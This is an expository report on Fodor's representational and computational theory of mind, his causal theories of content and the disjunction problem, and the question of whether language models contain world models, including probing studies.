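# Fodor's account of mental representation and the attribution of world models to machines

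## What a mental representation is and what a world model is

A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. For example, a person's belief about the date of a battle is correct or incorrect depending on when the battle took place. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) developed one of the most influential modern accounts of mental representation. He held that an agent thinks by computing over inner symbols, which stand for things in the world because of lawful causal links to those things. The term "world model" comes from psychology and artificial intelligence, not from Fodor's theory. In its loosest sense, it means an inner stand-in for an environment that guides what a system does. Philosophers have recently brought the two ideas together because both bear on whether anything inside large language models, the programs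 behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a model of the world or only of text.

### Content, vehicle and truth

Mary wants orange juice and believes there is some in the refrigerator, so she walks over to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* uses this case to illustrate folk psychology, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. If someone had finished the carton the night before, Mary's belief would be false, but she would still walk to the refrigerator.

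Mary's belief represents that there is orange juice in the refrigerator, and this is its content. The belief also has a vehicle, the physical state that carries the content, presumably some pattern of activity in her brain. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes the two by causal power. The vehicle is the structure that produces behaviour, and the content is what that structure means. Both notions are needed to explain Mary's error. There is no juice to cause her walk across the kitchen, so the cause must be in her, but her belief is mistaken because the refrigerator has no juice in it.

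A representation's truth condition is the way the world has to be for the representation to be true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if and only if the world is the way the believer takes it to be. A desire instead has a satisfaction condition, which is met if the world comes to fit the desire. Beliefs and desires are both propositional attitudes, mental states such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is the case. Different attitudes can have the same content. For example, Mary might believe, hope or fear that there is juice in the refrigerator. Fodor analysed each attitude as a relation to an inner symbol. On his account, to believe that there is juice is to have a symbol with that meaning that plays the role of a belief in reasoning and action. He held that such symbols combine like the words of a sentence, forming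 a "language of thought".

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes how Fodor, alongside Hilary Putnam and Noam Chomsky, argued early in his career against behaviourism, which tried to explain behaviour without inner mental causes. Fodor defended intentional realism, the view that a mature psychology will include states that are about things and that cause behaviour. He suspected that "belief" might be too vague a term for science, and claimed only that whatever states replaced beliefs would still be about things and cause behaviour.

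That position leaves a problem about content. A brain state has a location, a temperature and a pattern of electrical activity, but no property of that kind amounts to being about orange juice. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, said that a solution would have the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers" or "intends". The proposal that a dark cloud represents rain if observers take it as a sign of rain fails, because taking something as a sign already requires a mind that represents. "R represents rain if rain causes R" contains none of these words, but it has a serious fault. If a state represented whatever caused it, no state could be wrong, and Mary could not have made her mistake. Philosophers call an account that meets Fodor's demand naturalistic. Fodor regarded this demand as a minimum. He conceded that intuition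 alone decides which words to ban from C, and that a condition might meet the demand and still leave open which of several things a state represents.

### From Craik's small-scale model to the present definitions

The idea of an inner model has a separate history, usually traced to *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), in which the psychologist Kenneth Craik asked how thought can predict events. He proposed that a thinker translates an external process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back, for example by building a bridge to a design or by recognising that a prediction has come true. Machines of the time already did something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of various frequencies into a sum that rose and fell as the water would at a given place. Craik considered it a model of the tide, though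 it looked nothing like one, because it had a "similar relation-structure", meaning that it worked in the same way as the tide in the respects that mattered for the prediction.

Craik hypothesized that nervous systems do this too. An organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head, choose the best, and react to a danger before it arrives. Craik called all of this symbolism, and so combined two ideas that later theorists separated. One is that thought operates on symbols, which is Fodor's theme. The other is that thought shares the structure of what it is about.

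*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses the second idea in computer science. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, engineers have often supplied a model of the environment or trained a separate component to be one. The program then uses this model to plan, and the engineers know where the model is because they put it there. But nobody installed a model of the world in language models, so researchers who suspect that one has formed during training have to look for it, and they need to know what would count as finding it.

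Current usage does not settle what a world model is. Fortune (2026) reported on a wave of companies building "world models" for robots and physical environments, and quoted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who counts the term among the "most overloaded" in AI. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, but gives a relatively precise one from reinforcement learning. There, a world model is a learned component that predicts how the environment will change, coupled with one that predicts reward, so that a program can plan by simulating outcomes. A video generator that does not model actions or rewards does not meet this definition, though companies and researchers also call such systems world models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the subject matter to the physical world. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the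 states of that world change, built with finite computing resources and able to handle data of every perceptual kind. A system that takes in only text therefore does not qualify, however well it captures what the text describes.

Li and colleagues require much less. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera observes a living room and feeds a neural network that drives the motors. The network contains a world model if some simple function, applied to its internal state, yields a simplified picture of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Write w for the state of the real room, α for the camera, f₁ for the first part of the network, g for the function that reads the internal state, and φ for the function that takes the real room straight to the floor plan. The condition is then

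φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Going directly from the room to the floor plan must give the same result as going through the camera and the network. Both φ and g must be simple, since a complicated enough g could compute the floor plan itself, and its success would then show nothing about the network. Li and colleagues add that the model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could have extracted the floor plan from the raw camera image. This condition matters for language because statistics on which words occur near each other already contain a rough picture of some geography, so finding that picture inside a network may show only that it was in the data.

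These definitions differ partly in what questions a model could be used to answer. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that starts with a look-up table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a moving mechanical model of the solar system, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow. A full simulator can also be used to work out what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Li and colleagues' definition requires a map, while Craik's definition and the one used in reinforcement learning require at least an orrery.

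In this report, a world model is an inner representation that preserves the structure of a system's environment and guides its behaviour. This weak working definition comes from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, who adapted it from the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, describe world models as causal abstractions of real things and processes, which people use to see that a ball balances on a box more easily than a box on a ball. When asked which arrangement was easier to balance, GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, answered correctly ten times out of ten. When Yildirim and Paul replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. Changing the words for the shapes should not affect an answer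 based on a model of how solid objects behave, and they suggest that GPT-4's answers may have come from patterns in how often phrases occur together. The result is old by the standards of the field, but it illustrates the difference between answering correctly and answering from a world model.

Millière and Buckner refer to a system's "environment", where Yildirim and Paul refer to the real world, so a board game can count. They also insist that a match of structure is not enough, because such matches are everywhere and easy to find. The system's success at its task has to depend on the match. They leave open two stronger readings, on which a world model must also be globally coherent, or must support planning "offline" by running through possible futures. Craik's small-scale model supports such planning by design, so the working definition is weaker than the idea it descends from. Finding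 that a machine has a world model in this sense is therefore a modest result. The working definition has the advantage of not settling by definition the points that philosophers dispute. It also contains the word "representation", so a world model must meet whatever conditions a theory of content, such as Fodor's, sets for representations.

### Three things called correspondence

Philosophers on several sides of the debate say that a representation corresponds to the world, but they do not all mean the same thing. Sometimes they mean that the representation is true. Mary's belief that there is juice in the refrigerator, for example, corresponds to the facts if and only if there is juice in the refrigerator. Fodor accepts correspondence in this sense, and at the end of *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* he argues that a causal theory of content is compatible with the view that a true representation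 is one that corresponds to the way the world is.

Correspondence can also mean causal covariation, in which changes in one thing cause changes in another. For example, the column in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of the air. Causal covariation relates kinds of event over many occasions, so it can hold even when a particular belief is false. Fodor builds on this relation. In 1984 he called something along causal lines the best hope for a science of mind that takes representation seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes his attempts in 1987 and 1990 to make such a theory allow for error.

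Sameness of structure is a different relation from either. The positions of Kelvin's pulleys were related to one another as the water levels were, although no tide moved the pulleys. Fodor rejects sameness of structure as a general theory of content, but his stated target is resemblance, which he calls "certainly wrong" as an account of representation. Resemblance runs in both directions and representation does not, since a sitter resembles a portrait without representing it. Also, the concept of this tiger represents only one animal, however many others look exactly like it. Causation does better on both counts, because it runs in one direction and because tracks made by one tiger were not made by its double.

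Fodor does not discuss Craik's relation-structure in that paper, so extending the argument to it is a reconstruction. The point about the single tiger applies unchanged, because many different things can share one structure. The point about symmetry applies only where the match is one-to-one; a simplified map leaves things out, so it matches its territory in one direction only. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, *The Language of Thought* (1975) allows image-like representations to exist alongside sentence-like ones. But Fodor denied that likeness gives representations in general their content. Something can therefore fit his notion of a representation without fitting the working notion of a world model, and vice versa. A Fodorian symbol for tigers need not share any structure with tigers, and a structural match alone would not, for Fodor, be about anything.

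### Looking inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units with a numerical weight on each connection. Engineers feed it text, have it assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and adjust the weights to improve its predictions, often over trillions of words. They then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. An activation is the pattern of numbers inside the network while it processes a particular input. To find out what information an activation carries, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some feature of the input from the activation. Millière and Buckner use grammatical number as their example. Given a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might detect from the activations that the subject is plural. A successful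 probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. So researchers also carry out interventions, deliberate changes to an activation that test whether the output changes as predicted. If they erase the information about number and the model starts to produce the wrong verb form, the model was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner add that passing both tests does not make an activation a representation, because neither test shows that it can be correct or incorrect, and showing that requires a theory of content.

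People who agree on the working definition can still disagree about what probes and interventions have found. One dispute is over whether the states that researchers read off a network help to produce its output, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat as a Fodorian requirement. Another is over coherence, since a network might contain many accurate local representations that never form a single model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, requires a world model to be persistent, stable and updatable. A third dispute is over format, since a model could be laid out like a map, whereas Fodor thought that reasoning needs symbols with the structure of sentences. A fourth is over subject matter, because a system trained only on text may have states that are only about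 words. A fifth is over whether a system with a world model also has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein hold that believing takes stable dispositions to act as well as inner representations. On that view, a machine could have a good world model and believe nothing.

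## Fodor on thinking: computation over sentences in the head

Fodor analyzed attitudes as relations to inner symbols and called this analysis the representational theory of mind. He distinguished it from the computational theory of mind, on which the processes that lead from one thought to the next depend only on the form of those symbols, not on their meaning. The computational theory is the stronger claim, and someone could accept the representational theory without it.

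### Beliefs as relations to inner symbols

In a 1980 paper on "methodological solipsism", which Haugeland reprints in *Mind Design*, Fodor uses the example of thinking that Marvin is melancholy. To think this is to represent Marvin as melancholy, rather than as moody or morose. Fodor holds that this requires being related to an inner representation with that content. Changing the representation gives a different thought, for example that Sam is melancholy, and changing the relation gives a different attitude, such as hope or doubt. He thinks that any serious psychology needs at least these distinctions, and that anyone who wants more has to argue for them.

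He gave the theory a more exact form in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Bermúdez reprints in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). Let O be an organism, A an attitude such as believing, and P what the attitude is about, for example that it will rain. Then there is a relation R and a mental representation M such that M means that P, and

O has attitude A towards P if and only if O bears R to M.

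Fodor also used a shorthand, which he credited to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, in which a belief is a symbol in one's "belief box" and a hope is a symbol in one's "hope box". The boxes stand for the different causal roles of beliefs and hopes, not for places in the brain. Fodor added that a mental process is a causal sequence of such symbols. When someone thinks "It's going to rain, so I'll go indoors", a symbol that means the first part causes one that means the second.

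As Fodor admitted, this is too strong as it stands. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few had a symbol with that meaning in their heads before someone raised the question. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a harder case, in which a designer of chess programs complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful for predicting the program's moves, but no symbol in the program meant anything like "get the queen out early".

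Fodor replied by restricting the theory to thoughts that occur as steps in a mental process. If the chess program never consults a rule about its queen, the rule can be a by-product of how the program works, and no symbol has to express it. But the program computes over positions on the board, so it must represent those explicitly. Fodor also exempted some rules because a machine whose rules were all merely written down inside it would never do anything, since some part of it has to apply them. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", and he accepted that the theory would be false of any system whose thoughts had effects without being expressed in symbols.

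### The formality condition

The computational theory adds the formality condition, that mental processes respond only to the form of inner symbols. Fodor's 1980 paper explains form mostly by what it excludes. An operation is formal if it can be specified without mentioning truth, reference, meaning or any other semantic property. He conceded that he could not complete this list of semantic properties, and that the notion of form would have to remain "intuitive and metaphoric". Operations on a symbol's grammatical structure are formal, but Fodor also counted the rotation of a mental image as formal, and an image has no obvious grammar. The formality condition alone therefore does not show that people think in sentences.

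Fodor's view that thinking is computation over sentences in the head implies that two thoughts can differ in content only if their symbols differ in form. Fodor supported this with the case of Oedipus, who wants to marry Jocasta and does not know that she is his mother. His inner symbols for "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to the same woman, but he courts her because his desire contains the first symbol and not the second. If psychologists classified desires only by whom they were about, they would treat a desire to marry Jocasta and a desire to marry his mother as the same, and would fail to predict what he does.

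The condition also limits what a computational psychology can study. Nobody can know something false or see something that is not there, so knowing and seeing depend on how the world is. Strictly speaking, then, such a psychology can study belief but not knowledge. Thoughts with the same form can also differ in content. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill" in the same inner words, we can expect both to go to bed, but Sam's thought may be true and Misha's false. Fodor recommended keeping two ways of classifying thoughts, one by form and one partly by what they are about.

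### How a process blind to meaning preserves truth

*Psychosemantics* uses Sherlock Holmes to introduce the problem the computational theory is meant to solve. When Holmes explains how he came to suspect that a doctor had used a snake as a murder weapon, he lists the thoughts that caused his suspicion. That list is also a good argument for his conclusion. Fodor wanted to know how a physical system's thoughts could so often cause other thoughts that they support. His answer draws on formal logic and on the mathematician Alan Turing's work on computing machines.

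Suppose that a belief box contains two strings of shapes:

▲ → ●

▲

Suppose also that the system obeys one rule. If the box contains a shape, an arrow and another shape in a row, and also contains the first shape on its own, then the system adds the second shape on its own. The inference takes three steps:

1. The system searches the box for an arrow and finds one in the first string.
2. It compares the shape to the left of the arrow with the other string. Both are ▲, so they match.
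3. It copies the shape to the right of the arrow, and the box now also contains ●.

None of these steps depends on what the shapes mean. Now let ▲ mean that John ran, ● mean that Mary swam, and the arrow mean "if … then", as in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The system began with the beliefs that if John ran then Mary swam, and that John ran, and it has acquired the belief that Mary swam. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement is false when its first part is true and its second part is false, so if both original beliefs are true, the new one must be true. The same holds if ▲ means that it is raining and ● means that the street is wet.

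This works only because the rule preserves truth. A rule that added ▲ whenever the box contained ▲ → ● and ● would be equally mechanical, but it would sometimes lead from truths to a falsehood, because Mary may have gone swimming while John stayed at home. Logicians can prove which rules preserve truth, and engineers can build machines that follow them. Fodor compared a symbol's grammatical structure to the geometry of a key, which determines what locks the key will open. In a computer the "shapes" are electrical states, and in a brain they would presumably be neural states.

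Fodor considered this idea the only major advance of cognitive science over the psychology of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Earlier theorists had explained trains of thought by association, in which one idea calls up another because the two have occurred together. Association might explain why the thought of thunder follows the thought of lightning, but Fodor did not see how it could explain rational thinking. His own explanation is also limited. A system that reasons from false beliefs may reach false conclusions, and the worked example covers only deduction. Fodor acknowledged that a full theory of human rationality would also have to explain how people do science, and he did not expect to see one soon.

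A common objection is that the theory gives meaning no causal role. If someone intends to walk to the grocery store, they seem to go there because the intention is about the grocery store and not the post office, but on Fodor's view the form of the symbol drives the process. He replied in *Psychosemantics* that the laws of psychology are about content, while the mechanisms that sustain those laws are computational and belong one level down. He thought that other sciences above basic physics were arranged in the same way. He defended this reply at length, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy many philosophers consider the defence problematic. Some of them hold instead that computation can be sensitive to meaning, so that whether an inner symbol means "and" or "or" can affect the course of an inference. They then need a different explanation of why thinking tends to preserve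 truth, and so far few of them have tried to give one.

### Why the symbols should be like sentences

Fodor's original argument for a language of thought, in *The Language of Thought* (1975), starts from how psychologists explain choice, learning and perception. He argues that the only remotely plausible models of cognition treat it as computation, and that computation needs a system of representations as its medium. Since remotely plausible theories are better than none, he concludes that anyone who takes these models seriously is provisionally committed to such a system.

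An agent making a choice considers several possible actions, works out the probable consequences of each, ranks the consequences and acts accordingly. Most of these consequences never happen, so they cannot be among the causes of the choice, but the agent's representations of them can be. Behaviourists could not give this explanation because they allowed only actual events in the environment as causes.

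Fodor draws a more specific conclusion from learning experiments in which a subject sorts cards into piles and is rewarded for sorting correctly. Any finite series of rewards is compatible with indefinitely many rules, so the subject has to try some rules before others. According to Fodor, the order depends on how the subject formulates the rules. He cites a standard finding, reported by the psychologist Jerome Bruner and colleagues in 1956, that people prefer rules of the form "this and that" to rules containing "not" or "or". Putting all the red triangles in one pile gives the same result as putting everything that is either not red or not a triangle in the other, but subjects who reported the rule as "red triangles" typically learned it faster. Fodor concludes that the same rule can have different inner formulations, and that some are easier to arrive at than others.

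This is decent evidence that the form of a representation affects learning. The forms in question involve "and", "or" and "not", which are easier to find in sentences than in pictures. However, the argument is only as strong as the psychology it relies on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that evidence for representations in one domain may not carry over to another. Perception and animal navigation, for example, might use representations even if human reasoning doesn't use inner sentences.

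Fodor's second argument is from productivity, the apparently unlimited number of different thoughts a person could have. Someone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. A finite brain could manage this if it had a finite stock of symbols and rules for combining them, and could apply the rules again to their own results. In 1975 Fodor based the argument on people's ability to work out what to do in situations new to them. Critics can reply that a person only ever has a finite number of thoughts, and that the unlimited capacity is an idealisation that needs no explanation.

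The argument from systematicity avoids this reply because it concerns only thoughts that people can have. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If each thought were a single symbol without parts, we would have no reason to expect this, since the ability to think that John loves Mary does not bring with it the ability to think that 56 + 138 = 194. But if the thoughts are sentences, they contain the same three symbols in a different arrangement, and anyone who has the symbols and can arrange them can think both. Similarly, people who can infer that it is cold from "it is cold and it is wet" can draw the corresponding conclusion from any other pair of statements joined by "and". A single operation that detaches one part of such a sentence would explain this.

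Fodor treats systematicity as a fact about human thought that a theory of thought should explain. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs his 1987 argument, which begins with the observation that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". To conclude that thought is systematic too, he needs the further premise that to understand a sentence is to grasp the thought it expresses. Someone who rejects this premise can accept that language is systematic and still doubt that thought is. Even if thought is systematic, it may not consist of operations on sentences in the head, as Fodor proposes. Systematicity suggests that representations have parts that can be recombined, but maps and diagrams have such parts too. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn later used systematicity to argue against neural networks as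 models of the mind.

### What Fodor requires of beliefs

To defend his intentional realism, Fodor needed to say what would count as a psychology of beliefs and desires. In *Psychosemantics* he stipulates that a psychology endorses the propositional attitudes just in case it posits states that meet these conditions:

- They are semantically evaluable, which means that they have truth or satisfaction conditions.
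- They have causal powers. They cause behaviour and one another, and events in the environment cause them.
- The generalisations implicit in folk psychology are largely true of them. One such generalisation is that people who want something, and believe that they can get it only by doing a certain thing that is within their power, will try to do that thing if all else is equal.

The same state has to meet all of these conditions. Hamlet's belief that Claudius killed his father is true because of what Claudius did, and the same belief causes Hamlet to treat Gertrude badly. In *Fodor's Guide to Mental Representation* (1985), Fodor had already given almost the same list as a definition of realism about propositional attitudes. Realists, on this definition, hold that there are mental states that cause behaviour, do so in ways that at least roughly respect folk psychology, and are semantically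 evaluable.

In both works, then, these are conditions for realism about beliefs and desires, not for being a representation. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, read the 1987 list this way, as a stipulation about what it would take to vindicate folk psychology, and accept it for the sake of argument. Fodor's own theory contains representations that do not meet the third condition. When someone ties a shoe, the nervous system may search a representation of the visual scene for traces of a shoelace and send commands to bend the fingers. These are operations on mental representations, but folk psychology has no beliefs or desires that correspond to them. Fodor did not see this as a problem, since he never expected common sense to have a complete inventory of the mind. He also declined to say exactly how much of folk psychology must be true for there to be beliefs.

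Later writers on machines, including Goldstein and Levinstein, have used Fodor's conditions to test whether the inner states of language models are representations. This test is stricter than Fodor's own standard for representation, because a state inside a network could fail to behave like a belief and still be a representation in his sense, as the states involved in tying a shoe are.

Jones and colleagues also doubt that Fodor's theory meets his own standard. In 1987, Fodor proposed classifying thoughts for scientific purposes by their "narrow content", which is what a person's thoughts share with those of an exact physical duplicate in a different environment. But he also said that a thought classified this way can be true or false only once its environment is specified. Narrow content by itself therefore seems to fail the first condition on his list, semantic evaluability.

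### Sentences, models and maps

Fodor's theory implies that an agent's overall picture of the world consists of the sentences in its belief box, which the agent holds true, and whatever it could derive from them. This collection of sentences, like the individual symbols in it, need not share any structure with what it describes.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed a different account in *Mental Models* (1983), which took up Craik's idea of a small-scale model. On his account, people who understand a description build an inner model of the situation, whose parts stand for the things described and are related in the same way. They reason by inspecting the model. To check a conclusion, they look for another model that fits the premises but not the conclusion.

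Suppose someone hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the plate is to the left of the cup. On Fodor's account, the listener stores two sentences. To conclude that the fork is to the left of the cup, the listener also needs a rule that whenever x is to the left of y, and y is to the left of z, x is to the left of z. On Johnson-Laird's account, the listener mentally sets out a fork, a plate and a cup in a row and reads off the answer. The listener doesn't need a separate rule, because any row of three things already satisfies it.

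Sentences handle missing information better than models do. If the fork is to the left of both the plate and the cup, the order of the plate and the cup is unknown. Two sentences can leave that order open, but a model has to put the plate and the cup in some order, so the listener needs two models to cover the possibilities. Johnson-Laird's theory predicts that people will find such problems harder and will make mistakes by stopping after the first model.

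Both sides of this disagreement can accept that thinking is computation, since a computer program can build and search models by formal operations, and Fodor counted even the rotation of an image as formal. Johnson-Laird allowed for several formats of representation, so the dispute is not over whether thinking uses only sentences or none.

Maps raise a similar issue. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way using "cognitive maps". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a broad consensus that mammals do navigate with representations of spatial layout. Some philosophers go further and propose that human beliefs are relations to inner maps instead of inner sentences. A map is easier to update when things move. Redrawing one landmark in a new position changes its distances to all the others, whereas a list of sentences about those distances would need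 many separate corrections. But it is hard to see how a map could represent the belief that if one singer does not perform, either a certain conductor will appear or the concert will be cancelled. Negating a map does not produce another map, and neither does joining two maps with "or".

In *The Language of Thought*, Fodor had a related complaint about pictures. A picture of John with a bulging stomach could express the thought that he is fat, but it also shows his height, so it could equally well express the thought that he is tall. A thought can single out one of these features, but a picture cannot do so without something like a caption.

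He gave pictures a larger role in *LOT 2* (2008), where he distinguished "iconic" representations, such as photographs, from "discursive" ones, such as sentences. Any part of a photograph of a person is a photograph of some part of that person, but only some parts of a sentence are meaningful. "John ran" is a meaningful part of "John ran and Mary jumped", but "ran and Mary" is not. Fodor argued that perception probably holds some information in iconic form for a short time, before the perceiver applies any concepts to the scene. He did not think beliefs could be iconic, since an icon has no subject or predicate and cannot deny anything or state a condition. Burnston (2020), in *Fodor on imagistic mental representations*, criticises two proposals that Fodor made at different times for what imagistic representations do, but still describes his view of the mind as thoroughly computational, with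 discursive representations used everywhere up to the edges of perception and the control of movement.

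## Fodor on meaning: a symbol stands for its basic cause

The computational theory explains how inner symbols can interact through their form alone, but not why one symbol means "dog" and another means "cat", so Fodor needed a separate theory of content. He held that a symbol gets its content from its causes, and he spent much of the 1980s trying to say which causes count. In *Concepts*, Fodor (1998) writes the names of inner symbols in capitals, so DOG is the symbol people use to think about dogs. On his view, the content of a whole thought depends on the contents of its simple symbols and how they combine, so a theory of content can concentrate on simple symbols such as DOG.

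### The simple causal theory and the disjunction problem

Smoke means fire because fires cause smoke, and a tree stump's rings mean the tree's age because each year of growth adds a ring. Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske, the philosophers alluded to in the title of Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style", proposed that thoughts are about things for a similar reason.

Dretske made the idea more exact in 1981 with a notion of information, which Cohen, in *Information and Content*, sets out in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that p, for a receiver who already knows k, if and only if

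P(p | r, k) = 1 and P(p | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that p only if p is certain given the signal but was not certain without it. The link between them must also be more than a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would stay the same if the other room cooled down. Dretske identified the content of a mental state with the part of its information that does not follow from anything else the state carries.

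Unlike information in this sense, thoughts can be false. Suppose someone sees a distant fox on a dark night, and the fox causes DOG. We want to say that this person has mistaken a fox for a dog. But on the causal theory, DOG means whatever reliably causes it, and foxes in bad light are among its causes. DOG therefore correlates better with "dog or fox in bad light" than with "dog". If the better correlation determines the content, DOG means "dog or fox in bad light", and the person has made no mistake.

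This is called the disjunction problem, after the term for a statement or description formed with "or". Fodor argued in 1984 that whenever a symbol is supposed to mean S but T sometimes causes it too, we can say that it means "S or T", and then there is no error. He added that Dretske seemed to accept the assumption behind this argument, that a symbol's meaning depends on what would have caused it as well as what did. Dretske had discussed a planet that has both water (H₂O) and XYZ, an imaginary liquid with a different chemical make-up. He held that someone there who had learned the concept of water only from samples of XYZ would have a concept that means "H₂O or XYZ", since H₂O would have triggered it too.

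A dose of LSD, an electrode in the brain, or the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" could also cause DOG. Even when someone sees a real dog in good light, the dog causes DOG through a pattern of light on the retina. A causal theory has to explain why DOG means dog and not any of these other causes.

### Learning periods and normal conditions

Dretske tried to solve the problem by proposing that a symbol gets its content while someone is learning it. During this period, a teacher makes sure that only dogs cause DOG, so the symbol comes to mean dog. If a fox later causes DOG, the resulting thought is false.

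Fodor replied that no principled line separates learning a symbol from using it. He also pointed out that the proposal does not allow for errors with innate symbols, which nobody learns. But his main objection was that the proposal fails even if learning has a definite end. A pupil might see only dogs during training and then, a week after it ends, meet a fox that causes DOG. If the same fox had turned up a day before the training ended, it would have caused DOG then too. Since the link depends on what would have caused DOG as well as what did, the training linked DOG to dogs or foxes all along.

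Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the pupil for responding to a fox. Fodor rejected this answer because it makes the content of DOG depend on what the teacher intended the pupil to learn. Intentions already have content, so the theory would not be naturalistic. Cohen reports a further difficulty from the philosopher Barry Loewer, that a child might learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures and still mean aardvarks by it, not pictures of aardvarks.

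Stampe appealed to normal conditions instead. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so the number of rings represents its age, though the number may be wrong after a drought. Similarly, DOG might mean whatever causes it in good light, at a reasonable distance and with nothing in the way.

Fodor doubted that anyone could say which conditions are normal without relying on a purpose. If a voltmeter reads zero because its terminals have corroded, we say that it got the voltage wrong, rather than that it correctly reported "either no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know that its makers built it to measure voltage. A coin in someone's pocket has no such purpose. Its diameter varies with air temperature if body temperature stays fixed, and with body temperature if air temperature stays fixed. Fodor saw no reason to say that the coin represents one of these temperatures and that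 the other is a background condition.

He also argued that appealing to normal conditions would not solve the disjunction problem even if we could identify those conditions. Suppose that wood-boring insects leave extra rings in a tree. Rings represent age in normal conditions, but it does not follow that these rings misrepresent the tree's age. They might correctly represent the work of the insects. In the same way, DOG might mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light. A theory of error has to show that a symbol keeps its normal meaning in abnormal conditions, and anyone who appeals to normal conditions is assuming this without showing it.

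Fodor's own solution in 1984 relied on natural purposes. He proposed that the mechanisms that produce beliefs have functions, as hearts do, and that a symbol represents whatever causes it when these mechanisms work as they should. It followed that beliefs formed in normal circumstances cannot be false. He recognised this as a version of verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in the best circumstances for finding out, but accepted it anyway. He soon changed his mind, and by 1990 he was arguing against teleosemantics, the view that a state represents what it was selected to track. He argued that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's inner state means "fly" or "small black moving thing".

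### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor published a different solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990. It relies on how a symbol's causal links depend on one another, whereas earlier theories had tried to identify the occasions on which a symbol has its proper cause. For example, foxes cause DOG only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause DOG if everyone learned to recognise foxes.

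The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the theory as three conditions. A symbol "X" means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything other than Xs actually causes "X"s, its doing so depends on the law that Xs cause "X"s, and that law does not depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds at a time, and is not a matter of how the links came about.

As Fodor usually explained it, law A depends asymmetrically on law B if A would fail whenever B failed, but B would still hold if A failed. These laws hold only other things being equal, like the laws of geology, so a dog that nobody notices in a dark room is not an exception to the law that dogs cause the symbol DOG.

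The third condition excludes cases in which one link merely came first. In Pavlov's experiments, a bell made dogs salivate only because food already did, but salivation does not mean "food". The condition also covers a child who learns about aardvarks from pictures. Aardvarks would never have caused AARDVARK in this child if pictures had not done so first. But Fodor held that once the child has the symbol, pictures of aardvarks cause AARDVARK only because aardvarks do.

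We can test the theory on dogs and foxes by supposing that each law fails in turn and asking which others would fail with it. The table includes the disjunctive law that dogs-or-foxes cause DOG and the law that the question about Fido causes DOG.

| Law broken | Dogs cause DOG | Foxes cause DOG | Dogs-or-foxes cause DOG | The question causes DOG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs cause DOG | broken | fails | fails | fails |
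| Foxes cause DOG | holds | broken | fails | holds |
| Dogs-or-foxes cause DOG | holds | fails | broken | holds |
| The question causes DOG | holds | holds | holds | broken |

If dogs no longer caused DOG, a fox that looked like a dog would not cause it either, and the question about Fido would bring some other symbol to mind. If the thinker learned to tell foxes from dogs, the fox law would fail, and so would the disjunctive law, because it would no longer hold for foxes, but dogs would still cause DOG. If the thinker had never heard that Fido is a dog's name, only the link with the question would be missing. All the other links therefore depend on the dog law, which depends on none of them. This is why DOG means "dog", and a thought that applies DOG to a fox is false. If a symbol meant "dog or fox", it would be linked to both dogs and foxes, and neither link would depend on the other.

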